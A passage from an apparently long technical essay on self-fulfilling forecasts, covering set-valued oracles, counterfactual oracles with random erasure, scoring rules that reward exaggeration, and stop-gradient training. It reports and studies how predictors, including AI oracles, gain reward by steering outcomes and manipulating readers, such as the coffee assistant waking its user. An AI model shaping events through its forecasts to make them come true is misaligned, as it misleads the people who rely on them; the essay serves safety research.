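The least answer leaves out 0.6 and 0.9, although either would come true if announced alone. Heitzig thinks this is right because somebody who honestly starts from the baseline will not reach them. But that reasoning is about a person who keeps asking an oracle for single numbers and feeding the answers back. Depositors react to whatever the newspaper prints, so if it prints 0.9, they reach 0.9 in one step.

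Heitzig has an even-handed variant that includes every self-consistent number in the answer. It starts with the set of the baseline and all the self-consistent numbers and applies F from there, which yields the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains them all. In the bank run, this set must extend at least from 0.1 to 0.9.

### The founder's startup

Heitzig applies both variants to the founder who asks about her startup's chances. If she gets no answer, the startup succeeds with probability 0.4. If she hears a single number p, the probability becomes g(p), a smooth rising curve with g(p) = p at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Its slopes there are about 0.49, 1.17 and 0.79, so 0.1 and 0.9 are stable and 0.8 is unstable.

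If she hears a set, she looks only at its lowest and highest members. Let m be the midpoint between them and w the distance. Ambiguity unsettles her and pulls the outcome towards the baseline:

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) · g(m) + 0.6w · 0.4.

Starting from silence, the first round gives 0.40, and the second adds 0.31 because hearing 0.40 discourages her. The third adds, among others, 0.27, her reaction to hearing 0.31 and 0.40 together. The rounds extend the set down towards 0.1 and never cross the threshold at 0.8. The least answer consists of everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated points between there and 0.40. The even-handed answer is the whole interval from 0.10 to 0.90.

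Putting these answers back into the formula shows what each would do to the startup.

| What the founder hears | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |
| least answer (0.10 to 0.26 and scattered points up to 0.40) | 0.22 |
| least answer if only intervals are allowed (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.22 |
| even-handed answer (0.10 to 0.90) | 0.41 |

The example breaks the no-overshoot condition. If the founder hears "between 0.98 and 1.00", the ambiguity lowers her chances to 0.941, which is less than if she had heard either 0.98 (0.945) or 1.00 (0.950). Heitzig writes that the example meets neither hypothesis of Theorem 13 in full, but g is continuous and rises throughout, so the first hypothesis holds.

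Heitzig also attributes the scattered points to the overshoot, but this seems wrong. Although the condition fails near the top of the scale, it holds for every set between 0.10 and 0.40, and the rounds that start from silence never leave that range. The points are scattered because the oracle is allowed to report sets with gaps. Heitzig's appendix describes a reaction that satisfies both hypotheses and still yields only isolated points and their limit when every closed set is allowed. Requiring the oracle to report an interval removes the gaps, and in this example it gives 0.10 to 0.40.

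### What the designer still decides

Somebody has to choose the family of permitted sets and the variant. Heitzig replies that the least answer has no other adjustable parts, treats high and low values alike, and is deterministic, so an auditor can check it about as easily as any rule. Both variants are fixed in advance, and neither leaves the oracle anything to decide. He leaves open whether a canonical answer should say as little as possible or treat all equilibria alike. He also asks what can be said in general about the shape of the least answer, and when the two variants agree.

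The reply holds for the oracle but not quite for the designer. In the startup example, the choice of variant moves the founder's chances from 22 to 41 per cent. A designer who makes that choice once, for all questions, can hardly use it to favour or harm one particular company. But the choice still isn't neutral in its effects, and the lattice theory gives no reason to prefer one variant to the other.

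The baseline has even more influence. If the probability of a run without a forecast is 0.59, re-forecasting leads down and the newspaper prints "between 0.1 and 0.59". If it is 0.61, re-forecasting leads up and the newspaper prints "between 0.61 and 0.9". An error of two percentage points in estimating this probability can therefore turn one answer into the other. Heitzig regards a switch at this point as right, because where the dynamics lead changes there. That justifies the position of the switch, but the answer is still sensitive to small errors near it. It is also hard to define what "no forecast" means for a newspaper that publishes one every week, since depositors may read a missing forecast as bad news.

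Under the conditions of Theorem 13, announcing the least interval cannot move the outcome in the opposite direction from re-forecasting from the baseline. For a shaky bank with a baseline of 0.85, the newspaper would print "between 0.85 and 0.9" and the probability of a run would end up between about 0.86 and 0.9. An audited rule that considered harm could have announced 0.1 instead. Heitzig's rule cannot do this, because he wants to exclude any consideration of consequences. People who care mainly about unnoticed steering may accept this limitation, but it leaves the depositors considerably worse off.

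The rule also widens answers when there is only one self-consistent number to report. Take f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p again, where only 0.4 is self-consistent, and let the baseline be 0.8. The set rule reports "between 0.4 and 0.8", because every strongly self-consistent set must contain the baseline. Given the no-overshoot condition, the true probability after that report lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the upper half of the interval describes only what would have happened if the oracle had made no report. Both variants share this defect. One could change the rule to report a single number whenever only one is self-consistent, but the answer would then change suddenly when a second one appears.

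### What a reader does with a range

A person who receives a single probability can rank the available actions by their expected results. With a credal set, as Singh and colleagues explain, one action is clearly better than another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the set, and often neither of two actions meets that condition.

Suppose a depositor loses 100 dollars by staying if there is a run, while withdrawing costs 30 dollars in any case. Withdrawing is the better choice when the probability of a run is above 0.3. If the report gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3, the depositor should stay. If it gives a range of 0.1 to 0.9, the depositor needs a further rule to turn the range into a decision. Depositors who prepare for the worst or take the midpoint withdraw, while those who hope for the best stay. If most depositors prepare for the worst, the even-handed report could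 bring on the run by itself. The construction takes this into account, because f(C) already includes the way people read ranges, but the outcome then depends on their reading habits because the oracle declined to choose.

Philosophers have long argued about this gap. In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) quotes Isaac Levi's view that settling on an exact number can be unwarranted and arbitrary given the evidence. Heitzig declines to pick for a similar reason. Elga and others object that nobody who represents belief by sets has a plausible account of how to act on them, a challenge that *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* tries to meet. Heitzig doesn't have to settle what rational people should believe, but anyone who uses his oracle will need an account of how to act on its answers.

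Experiments suggest that people interpret ranges very differently. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a study by Johnson and Slovic in which Americans read that a chemical in drinking water most likely caused cancer in one person in a million, but that the true figure could be anything from zero to ten in a million. About half of them took the highest number as the correct one. In a study by Dieckmann and colleagues, people who accepted climate change more readily tended to see the higher values in a range of predicted warming as more likely, or to imagine a bell curve. Those who accepted it less tended to favour the lower values or a flat distribution. This tendency weakened when the researchers explained how to read the range.

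These experiments mostly concerned unknown facts rather than outcomes that depend on how readers react to a forecast, so they apply only loosely here. They do suggest that wording could reintroduce the choice that reporting a set is meant to remove. "Up to 90 per cent" and "as low as 10 per cent" can describe the same interval, and whatever writes the sentence decides which phrase depositors see. An oracle that must report the whole set but also writes the text around it could still steer depositors, so the fixed rule would have to cover the wording too.

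The usual advice for ranges would undo Heitzig's construction. In its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, the European Food Safety Authority recommends giving a central estimate along with the range, because people otherwise tend to focus on one end. It makes an exception for the rare distributions with several peaks, which the even-handed answer somewhat resembles. The oracle could work out a single figure, since the founder's startup succeeds with probability 0.41 after she hears "between 0.10 and 0.90". But adding 0.41 to the report would change its effect. If she heard 0.41 alone, her chances would fall to about 0.32.

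Conditional forecasts sometimes avoid the problem. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) have the forecaster give a separate probability for each value of some variable through which the forecast acts. Their example is an epidemic in which a forecast of many infections prompts social distancing, which then prevents them. No single forecast is right, but "many cases without distancing, few with it" is. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the chosen variable, and nothing else connects the forecast to the outcome, each conditional question has exactly one correct answer and nobody has to report a set. The founder could learn her chances with and without a second round of investment. She would not learn how likely the investment is, which may be the part that depends on what investors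 read.

### Reports that nobody ever makes

To apply the rule, the oracle needs f(C) for every part of every set it considers. With eight binary digits there were 255 single announcements to query, but the same digits allow 32,640 intervals (including single numbers) and about 6 × 10⁷⁶ sets of any shape. Theorem 13 reduces the work to querying single numbers along one path, but only if the no-overshoot condition holds, which depends on how people react to ranges.

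For intervals, Heitzig rounds the ends outwards to a fixed number of decimals, so there are finitely many candidates and the search must stop. With two decimals, the rounded interval contains the exact one and is self-consistent to within a hundredth. He extends the method to events with more than two outcomes by using polytopes (solid shapes with flat faces) and fixing their possible orientations beforehand.

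The harder task is estimating the reactions. Heitzig trains a network to predict the probability of the event for any hypothetical report. Each prediction is a single number, so he can use ordinary scoring against what happened and avoid the known impossibility results about scoring forecasters who report sets. The search then assembles the set from these predictions. He also requires that training not reward the network according to which fixed point the search finds. His third open question is how to estimate f for reports that the oracle never makes. Errors in those estimates could change the answer, just as they could under an audited rule.

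Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show how hard this can be even for single numbers. They study when past records are enough to estimate the effect of a prediction on the outcome. If the old system used a fixed formula to compute each prediction from the features of the case, the records are generally not enough. Cases with the same features always received the same prediction, so any difference in outcomes might come from the features or from the prediction.

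Heitzig's rule is a fixed formula. Because it always gives the same answer to the same question, it is easy to audit, but its records provide little evidence of what any other answer would have done. Adding some randomness to the predictions would help, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove, but chance would then sometimes replace the canonical answer with a different one, and in the bank run that could decide whether depositors queue. Their result for predictions that take only certain discrete values is easier to apply, since rounding already makes Heitzig's reports discrete. Two nearly identical banks on either side of a rounding boundary would receive slightly different intervals. Comparing the banks could show how depositors' responses differ between neighbouring reports such as "0.10 to 0.30" and "0.10 to 0.31", but it would reveal much less about how they would respond to "0.10 to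 0.90" if the newspaper had never printed anything like it.

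## The view that one should ask only about answers nobody reads

Heitzig keeps the forecast's influence and removes the choice among answers. In an older proposal, the newspaper instead asks how likely a run would be if nobody read the answer. Depositors cannot react to a forecast they never see, so the only correct answer is the baseline. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) showed in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* how to train a system, which they called a *counterfactual oracle*, to give this answer. They wanted to stop a very capable system from manipulating its users through its answers.

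### Scoring only the unread answers

The oracle first commits to an answer o, and a lottery then decides what happens to that answer. With a small probability ε, the system hides it from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. Otherwise people read the answer, and the oracle's reward is zero whatever happens next. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the hidden case an *erasure* and write the reward as

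R = I_E · S(F, o),

where F is the outcome, S is a proper scoring rule, and I_E is 1 if erasure happens and 0 if it does not.

Only erasures can affect the expected reward. When one happens, nobody has read o, so the event has the same probability for every o. The reaction function that matters for the reward is therefore a flat line at the baseline, and a flat line crosses the diagonal once. (An interventional query is different, because it sets the answer to q and lets people react to it.)

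In the bank run example, with a baseline of 0.3, squared error and ε = 0.05, the expected penalty for answering o is 0.05 × [(o − 0.3)² + 0.21]. This is 0.0105 for an answer of 0.3, 0.0125 for 0.1 and 0.0285 for 0.9. If the newspaper scored the answers that depositors had read, 0.1 and 0.9 would do equally well. Under erasure, 0.9 is a bad forecast, and this will be visible in the scored episodes.

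The oracle also cannot behave well only in the scored episodes, because they are drawn at random after it answers. The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* treats this as central. If the oracle cannot predict the draw, its training questions do not differ systematically from the questions people use it to answer.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same argument with a diagram of two parallel worlds. People read the oracle's answer in the real world but not in the other. The reward depends on the world where nobody reads the answer, so the oracle gains nothing by changing the real world, although its answer may still change it.

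The baseline is also easier to interpret than a self-consistent forecast, which can have very little to do with the situation people are asking about. Suppose readers always react to a forecast by making the event one percentage point more likely than the forecast said, capped at 100%. The only self-consistent forecast is then 100%, whether the baseline is 20% or 80%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies, with a small neural network as the oracle. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people saw it, the profit was 70 per cent of that baseline plus 60 per cent of the forecast, so a company with a baseline of 6 and a forecast of 6 made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on the ones people read. By this formula, a forecast equal to the baseline is too low by 30 per cent of the baseline, which would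 give a mean squared error of about 19 if people asked about every company equally often. Each company had only one self-consistent forecast (10.5 for the company with a baseline of 6), so the experiment shows what the oracle learns but does not test it where several forecasts are self-consistent.

### What erasure costs

A very simple learner could average the outcomes of erased episodes for similar banks. To estimate a baseline of 0.3 with a standard error of two percentage points, it would need 525 erasures. At ε = 0.05, that takes 10,500 forecasts, or about a year of weekly forecasts for 200 banks, and the learner does not use the outcomes of the other 9,975. At ε = 0.01, it takes about five years. A better learner would need fewer cases, but it would still leave the same share of outcomes unused.

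Participants in the forum thread *problems with counterfactual oracles* worried for this reason about erasure being very rare. They added that a long record of zero rewards might mislead the learner, and suggested skipping the update when people have read the answer, instead of recording a zero.

Erasure also deprives people of forecasts, which matters most in medicine. A hospital that uses a risk score treats its high-risk patients, so fewer of them fall ill, and a new score fitted to those records would underestimate their risk. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes withholding the score from a random group and fitting the next version to that group alone. Patients who got a score but no treatment can't replace this group. The paper's worked example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can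 help to prevent. Women in the holdout group get ordinary care, but their risk is somewhat higher because doctors without the score are less accurate in choosing who should get aspirin.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to use a holdout group is often the less ethical choice, since the alternatives leave everybody with an inaccurate score. Under their assumptions, with a well-chosen holdout group, the total cost grows only as the two-thirds power of the population. A population eight times as large therefore has about four times the total cost, or half the cost per patient.

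A lottery has one advantage over ordinary silence. If depositors know that the newspaper withholds some forecasts at random, they can't infer anything about the bank from a missing forecast.

### Imagining the erasure instead

One could avoid these drawbacks by asking the system merely to suppose that nobody reads its answer. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the erasure happens only in the system's planning model. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a Scientist AI could estimate probabilities on the assumption that its output is deleted at once, while a second copy checks whether revealing the answer would do harm. They also warned that if the assumption contradicts the training data, any probability may look acceptable.

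But if people read every answer, no new outcome can reveal an error in the estimated baseline, which is what would happen if nobody read the answer. Boeken and colleagues distinguish a forecast's correctness under conditions that can still occur after its release from its correctness under conditions that cannot. If a real lottery decides which answers are withheld, the condition "nobody reads this" sometimes occurs. It never occurs when the erasure is only imagined, so the estimate then depends on how well the system generalises.

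Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, examine that generalisation in large language models. Text from the past contains no case in which the model's own output affected what it was predicting, and none in which the output should have had an effect but did not. Training therefore favours neither taking this influence into account nor ignoring it. If the model does take it into account, they expect it to favour outcomes that are easy to predict, which need not be good ones. One also cannot rely on people to resist a bad forecast. For example, someone told that a share price will fall does better by selling, even if all the shareholders would prefer it to rise.

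Their first remedy is to ask for a prediction of a world in which nobody sees the model's predictions. But people seldom ignore a powerful predictor, so the model may look for an explanation, such as a deceptive AI having already taken control. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer that people commit in advance to ignoring the output if a random number generator gives a certain result, and that the prompt specifies that it did. The model may still suspect that somebody rigged the generator. If it thinks the chance of this is one in 10,000, and the result has a probability of one in 1,000 under a fair draw, seeing the result raises the probability of rigging to about 9 per cent. If the result has a probability of one in 20, the figure is only 0.2 per cent, which is another reason not to make erasure too rare.

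Another option is to ask only about the past, which a prediction cannot affect. This doesn't help a newspaper that wants to know whether there will be a bank run next month.

### The reader is in a different world

Heitzig objects that the counterfactual question is about a situation the questioner is never in, because anyone who asks and then reads the answer makes the premise "assuming I never learn this" false. If the outcome depends on what that person comes to believe, Heitzig argues, the answer describes a situation that isn't the actual one. A participant in *problems with counterfactual oracles* had made a similar point and added that the error could be arbitrarily large. The reply was that an oracle that isn't looking for self-fulfilling answers would hopefully cause only small accidental effects.

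The size of these errors depends on the reaction function. In the bank-run example, a published baseline of 0.3 would be off by only about five percentage points if depositors treated it like any other forecast.

The traffic example can be much worse. Suppose again that f(p) = 1 − p, and that a jam on the motorway has probability 0.9 if the radio broadcasts no forecast. The motorway takes 20 minutes when clear and 60 when jammed, while a back road always takes 40. A driver who hears and believes a forecast of 0.9 expects the motorway to take 56 minutes on average, and so takes the back road. Most other drivers do the same, so the probability of a jam falls to 0.1 and the motorway would have taken 24 minutes on average. The forecast was correct for the case without a broadcast, but the driver who followed it lost an average of 16 minutes. The self-consistent forecast of 0.5 would have made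 both roads equally attractive.

For a warning, though, people often need the unread answer. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk of a blood clot is 50 per cent untreated and 10 per cent treated, and whose doctor treats in proportion to the score. A score of 30 per cent could then be self-consistent, because it prompts a milder treatment that leaves the risk at 30 per cent. For example, the risk after treatment could be f(p) = 0.5 − (2/3)p for scores p up to 0.6. If the doctor instead sees the baseline of 50 per cent, the patient gets more treatment and the risk falls to about 17 per cent. The score is then off by about 33 percentage points, but the patient is much better off than with the self-consistent score. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the general point that risk warnings ought to defeat themselves.

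A defender of erasure can reply that users are able to work out the rest. This seems right when the reader controls the response and understands its effects, as when a doctor who knows what a drug does chooses a dose from the untreated risk. It works less well for a crowd. A driver who hears that the chance of a jam is 0.9 may infer that others will leave the motorway and that a jam is therefore unlikely. If all drivers reason that far, they all return to the motorway and cause the jam. If they reason one step further, they leave again. Depositors who start from 0.3 and reason in the same way end up at 0.1. In both cases readers have to redo the forecast themselves, and to do that they need to know the reaction function, which the oracle's answer does not include.

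The conditional forecasts of Boeken and colleagues supply some of what is missing. They cover every possible response, including no response, so they include the baseline. But a driver still can't learn from them what the other drivers will do.

### When there is more than one forecaster

Erasing an oracle's answer stops forecasts from influencing the outcome it predicts only if nobody else publishes a similar one. Hudson and Treutlein (2023), in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle makes its forecast as if nobody will see it but people will see the other oracle's forecast. Each forecast therefore depends on how people would react to the other, and the two oracles are in equilibrium only at a self-consistent answer.

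With independent lotteries this conclusion needs a small correction. Suppose two newspapers forecast the bank run, and depositors react to a number in the same way whether they read it in one paper or both. When the first paper's forecast is erased, the second paper still prints its own number q with probability 1 − ε. The first paper's best forecast is therefore

(1 − ε) f(q) + 0.3ε,

and the same holds for the second paper. Solving for forecasts that are best replies to each other gives the following.

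| Newspapers | Erasure probability | Forecasts in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| one | any | 0.3 |
| two, sharing one lottery | any | 0.3 |
| two, separate lotteries | 5% | 0.117 |
| two, separate lotteries | 1% | 0.103, 0.614 or 0.882 |
| three, separate lotteries | 5% | 0.101, 0.603 or 0.896 |

With two papers and separate lotteries, only one answer remains if the erasure probability exceeds about 4.7 per cent in this example. But that answer is 0.117, close to the self-consistent 0.1 and far from the baseline that each paper set out to estimate. With a third paper, each paper's two competitors are both silent only once in 400 times, and all three answers return. The papers can avoid this by sharing a lottery, which a commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* also had in mind, but this requires competitors to coordinate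 and go silent together.

A single oracle can run into the same problem. If the answer to an editor's question is erased and the editor asks a second copy, the first copy may anticipate this. Its forecast would then describe a world in which the editor has read the second copy's answer, so Armstrong and O'Rourke rule out asking again. Hudson and Treutlein doubt that people would comply, because users want answers to all their questions and could easily rephrase one or break it into parts, which would leak information from the hidden answer.

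This can happen even if the system does not recognise itself. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* considers a predictor whose model of the world includes a machine that it does not understand in detail, but whose forecasts always seem to come true. To predict that world, the predictor has to guess a forecast that would come true once made, and there may be several.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that having a model ignore its own output is probably not enough, and that one should ask about worlds with no powerful AI. Hudson and Treutlein reach a similar conclusion but point out that nobody knows how to train a model for this. A lottery can hide an answer, but it cannot occasionally produce a world in which oracles are impossible. Predictions about such a world would also be less useful. They might contain good AI safety research but would be a poor guide to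 policies for delaying advanced AI.

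## The view that scoring and training must be repaired

Erasure changes which forecasts count towards the reward. Some of the researchers who examined it have also asked whether people could read every forecast without the predictor gaining anything by influencing them. They think the danger starts with the reward, because a predictor that is rewarded more when events are easier to predict has an incentive to make them easier to predict. They have tried to remove that incentive by changing the score, changing the training procedure, and making predictors compete.

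### What a predictor earns in the bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues consider a forecaster that knows the reaction function and announces the forecast with the best expected score. If it announces probabilities p and the outcomes then have probabilities q, its expected *quadratic score* is 2p·q − |p|². Here p·q means multiplying the two probabilities of each outcome and adding the products, and |p|² is p·p. With two outcomes, this equals 1 minus twice the expected squared error, so it ranks forecasts exactly as squared error does. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Language models learn to predict text by maximising this score.

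| Announced probability of a run | Resulting probability | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 0.082 | 0.844 | −0.314 |
| **0.1** | **0.100** | **0.820** | **−0.325** |
| **0.6** | **0.600** | **0.520** | **−0.673** |
| **0.9** | **0.900** | **0.820** | **−0.325** |
| 0.973 | 0.937 | 0.880 | −0.252 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 | minus infinity |

The self-consistent answers 0.1 and 0.9 earn the same score because they are equally far from 0.5 and so leave equally little doubt about what will happen. The answer 0.6 is just as accurate but earns a much lower score, because the outcome is then close to a coin toss and hard to predict.

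Under the quadratic score, the forecaster does better by declaring a run certain than by announcing any of the three self-consistent forecasts. A run then has probability 0.946, so the forecast is wrong by more than five percentage points, and the bank is worse off than after any self-consistent forecast. This preference comes from a score that looks neutral, combined with a reaction function that happens to allow slightly more certainty at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Nobody gave the forecaster the goal of making the bank fail.

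The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster that calls something certain and is wrong. The forecaster therefore avoids announcing 1, but it still exaggerates. Its best announcement is 0.973, which makes the probability of a run 0.937.

### Why exaggeration pays

Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecast p when the event really has probability p. Under the quadratic score, for example, G(p) = p² + (1 − p)². If the score and the reaction function are smooth, raising the announcement slightly changes the expected score at the rate

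G″(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)G′(p).

The part with f(p) − p measures the change in accuracy, and the part with f′(p) measures what the forecaster gains by making the event easier to predict. At a self-consistent forecast the accuracy part is zero, so the error from a small exaggeration barely lowers the score, but the influence part usually isn't zero. In the bank run, a forecaster that announces 0.91 instead of 0.9 is wrong by 0.4 percentage points, which lowers its score by about 0.00003. But the announcement also makes a run slightly more likely and so easier to predict, which raises the score by about 0.01.

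This does not depend on having several self-consistent answers. Oesterheld and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which reporting the true belief has a strictly higher expected score than any other report) and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function with that probability as its only self-consistent forecast under which some other forecast scores better. In these cases, the public even dampens the forecaster's influence. In the earlier example, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, only 0.4 is self-consistent. Announcing 0.4 earns a quadratic score of 0.52, but announcing 0 earns 0.6, even though the event then has probability 0.2.

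Their Theorem 2 shows that such cases are the rule. If a smooth reaction function is drawn at random from any sufficiently spread-out distribution, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-consistent and score-maximising. The formula above shows why: a forecast has both properties only if the reaction function happens to be flat there or G is lowest there, which is at 0.5 for the two scores in the table. The theorem leaves out forecasts of 0 and 1. If a forecast of 1 made the event certain, it would be self-consistent and earn the highest possible score.

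The same formula limits the error. Where the score is at its maximum, and the announcement is not 0 or 1, the two parts cancel, so

p − f(p) = f′(p) · G′(p)/G″(p).

For the quadratic score, the ratio G′/G″ is p − 0.5, so the error is at most half the steepest slope of the reaction function. For the logarithmic score, it is at most about 0.22 times that slope. Oesterheld and colleagues prove these bounds for any number of outcomes and include announcements of 0 and 1. With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the best announcement under the logarithmic score is about 0.176, which gives the event a probability of 0.288. The error of 11 percentage points is almost equal to the bound. If the slope is below 1, the distance between the announcement and the self-consistent forecast is at most the bound divided by 1 minus the slope.

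In their simulations with two outcomes and straight-line reaction functions, the largest errors reached these bounds for every slope up to 0.5. A forecaster with little influence can therefore still be noticeably wrong. Suppose each percentage point announced moves the event's probability by only a tenth of a point, and the self-consistent forecast is 0.944. The forecaster then maximizes the expected quadratic score by announcing 1, although the event's probability after that announcement is 0.95.

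They also drew 1,000 random linear reaction functions for questions with five outcomes, and 948 of the runs finished within the time limit. The best-scoring forecast was on average a distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it produced, about the same as overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. In a quarter of the runs, the distance was above 0.138. The error correlated somewhat more strongly with the self-consistent forecast's distance from even odds (0.41) than with the strength of the public's reaction (0.31). These are toy functions that weren't fitted to a real audience, but they show that large errors can occur without a specially constructed example.

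### Rewriting the score

The error depends on G′/G″, and with two outcomes a scoring rule can make this ratio tiny at every p. If G(p) is proportional to e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K everywhere, so a large enough K makes the error as small as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues' Theorem 5 is based on this idea.

The drawback is that the score is very uneven. The bank-run function's steepest slope is 1.245, so guaranteeing an error below one percentage point requires a K of about 125. The score then penalizes an error in a forecast near 2/3 about a billion times as heavily as the same error near 1/2. A network trained on this score would learn very little about questions whose answers lie in the lower part of the scale. Any scoring rule with such a guarantee has this drawback, since Theorem 6 shows that the variation in stakes must grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

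The rule also strongly favors one self-consistent answer over the others. Because e^(Kp) rises with p, the best-scoring announcement is about 0.913, which gives a run a probability of about 0.908. With e^(−Kp) instead, the forecaster announces about 0.095. Both forecasts are accurate to within a percentage point, so the repair has made the forecaster nearly truthful, but whether the bank probably fails depends on the sign of the exponent in the score.

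Even the wording of the question can determine the outcome. If the newspaper keeps the rising rule but asks for the probability of *no* run, the forecaster chooses the highest self-consistent answer, and the bank probably survives.

More generally, an appendix to the same paper proves that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, a self-consistent forecast that lies between two others never scores best among them. In the bank run, a forecaster that picks the self-consistent forecast with the best score will therefore never announce 0.6. The scoring rule determines whether the lowest or the highest self-consistent forecast scores better, though the two tie under the quadratic and logarithmic scores here.

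With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee even a nearly truthful forecast. For any given strength of reaction, every proper scoring rule has some reaction function under which the best-scoring forecast is off by more than a fixed amount (Theorem 7). With three outcomes, the possible forecasts form a triangle, crossed by curves on which G is constant. The proof takes a short piece of such a curve and constructs a public whose reaction makes the outcome more predictable as the forecast moves along it. Moving the forecast lowers the forecaster's score slightly, but the added predictability raises it by more.

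The error that the proof guarantees is small, about 0.013 times the strength of the reaction when the reaction is weak. So the theorem rules out a perfect repair but leaves open whether a good one exists. Still, many important questions have more than two outcomes, and for those no choice of score can eliminate the problem.

### Training that leaves out the forecast's influence

The other possibility is to keep an ordinary score and change how the predictor learns from it. A predictor that adjusts its forecast while treating the probability of the event as given responds only to the accuracy part of the formula, G″(p)(f(p) − p). Programmers call this a *stop-gradient*, after a command that makes a training algorithm treat a quantity as constant. Treutlein and Hudson show in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that such training can settle only at self-consistent forecasts. Because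 G″ is positive, the adjustment is zero only where f(p) = p.

A lot of ordinary training already has this form. Suppose the newspaper publishes its network's forecast of 0.3 and a run follows. The training algorithm computes how the score would have changed if the forecast had been 0.31 and the run had still happened, and adjusts the network accordingly. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a forecast of 0.31 might have made the run more likely. Averaged over many outcomes, these adjustments move the forecast towards f(p).

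Other procedures do take the forecast's influence into account. A system that tries announcements at random, records the average score of each and then uses the best one will end up announcing 1, which scores 0.892. Treutlein and Hudson note that policy gradients, a standard method of reinforcement learning, also lead to score-maximising forecasts.

The two kinds of training can lead from the same starting point to very different forecasts. In one example, the bank-run forecaster starts at 0.55 and adjusts in small steps under the quadratic score. With a stop-gradient, the forecast falls to 0.1, as it does under repeated re-forecasting. If the adjustment also counts the forecast's influence, the forecast rises to 1, because the starting point above which forecasts rise is then about 0.516 instead of 0.6.

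Small steps toward f(p) can also settle where full retraining does not. In the traffic example with f(p) = 1 − p, retraining alternated between 0.3 and 0.7 forever, whereas small steps settle at 0.5.

Two other arrangements have roughly the same result. In *no-regret learning*, the forecaster's regret is how far its total score falls short of what it would have received by announcing the true probabilities, given the events that actually happened. Treutlein and Hudson prove that, under mild conditions, the average regret goes to zero exactly when the average forecasting error does. The forecasts need not converge, since the forecaster could announce 0.1 one week and 0.9 the next without accumulating regret. In a prediction market, each trader has so little influence on the published price that they gain little by exaggerating. If the newspaper printed the average forecast of 100 equal traders,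 each rewarded by the quadratic score, and the market had settled near 0.9, the printed forecast would be about 0.907, roughly a quarter of a percentage point above the resulting probability of a run.

Treutlein and Hudson prefer these methods to score maximisation because the forecasts are true and nothing optimises the choice among them. As with re-forecasting, the starting point largely determines which forecast training reaches. Treutlein and Hudson add that these methods are safer if there is only one self-consistent forecast and it is safe, or if one picked at random is likely to be safe.

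The bank run does not clearly meet either condition. If the starting numbers were spread evenly between 0 and 1, four in ten would end at 0.9. A real network's starting number would also not be random. A network trained on a lot of financial journalism may well start with a high estimate for any bank that people ask about, because people mostly ask about banks in trouble. Stop-gradient training would then move its estimate to 0.9. This training removes the incentive to steer, but it corrects the network's initial leaning only as far as the nearest answer that comes true.

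### How the incentive can return

A stop-gradient in the training code does not guarantee that the whole process ignores influence. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this problem in a setting broader than forecasting. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data caused by its own predictions or behaviour, as when a recommender system changes which people use the service. Such a system can improve its results by doing its task better or by changing the data so that the task becomes easier. Ordinary training may never reveal the second option to the system, which is what designers want, but a change to the learning algorithm can reveal it unintentionally.

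The University of Cambridge's summary of an earlier version, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, gives the example of an assistant that predicts when somebody wants coffee. The assistant learns that the person drinks coffee in the morning, so it wakes them up when they try to sleep in, which makes the prediction come true. The experiments used *population-based training*, in which many copies of a system learn side by side and modified copies of the most successful ones replace the weakest. Systems trained this way learned to act for later rewards, even though each was rewarded only for immediate results. The outer loop, which selected the copies to replace, compared total results, and systems that had arranged easier tasks for themselves did better.

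A similar outer loop would undo stop-gradient training in the bank run. Suppose an engineer trains three forecasters and keeps the one with the highest average score. Two were trained with stop-gradients and ended at forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9, so each averages 0.82. The third has a bug that let its training take into account the forecast's influence on the outcome. It ended at a forecast of 1 and averages 0.892, so the engineer keeps it.

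Even if every forecaster is free of bugs, choosing the one with the better record can mean favoring forecasts that make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues therefore keep the consequences of released answers from influencing the choice between saved versions of the Predictor.

Training only on historical records does not solve the problem, because such records favour neither a predictor that accounts for its forecast's influence nor one that ignores it. In their earlier discussion of oracles, Hudson and Treutlein call a predictor *consequence-blind* if it ignores any link between its answer and the world. They think such a predictor would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that makes it more likely.

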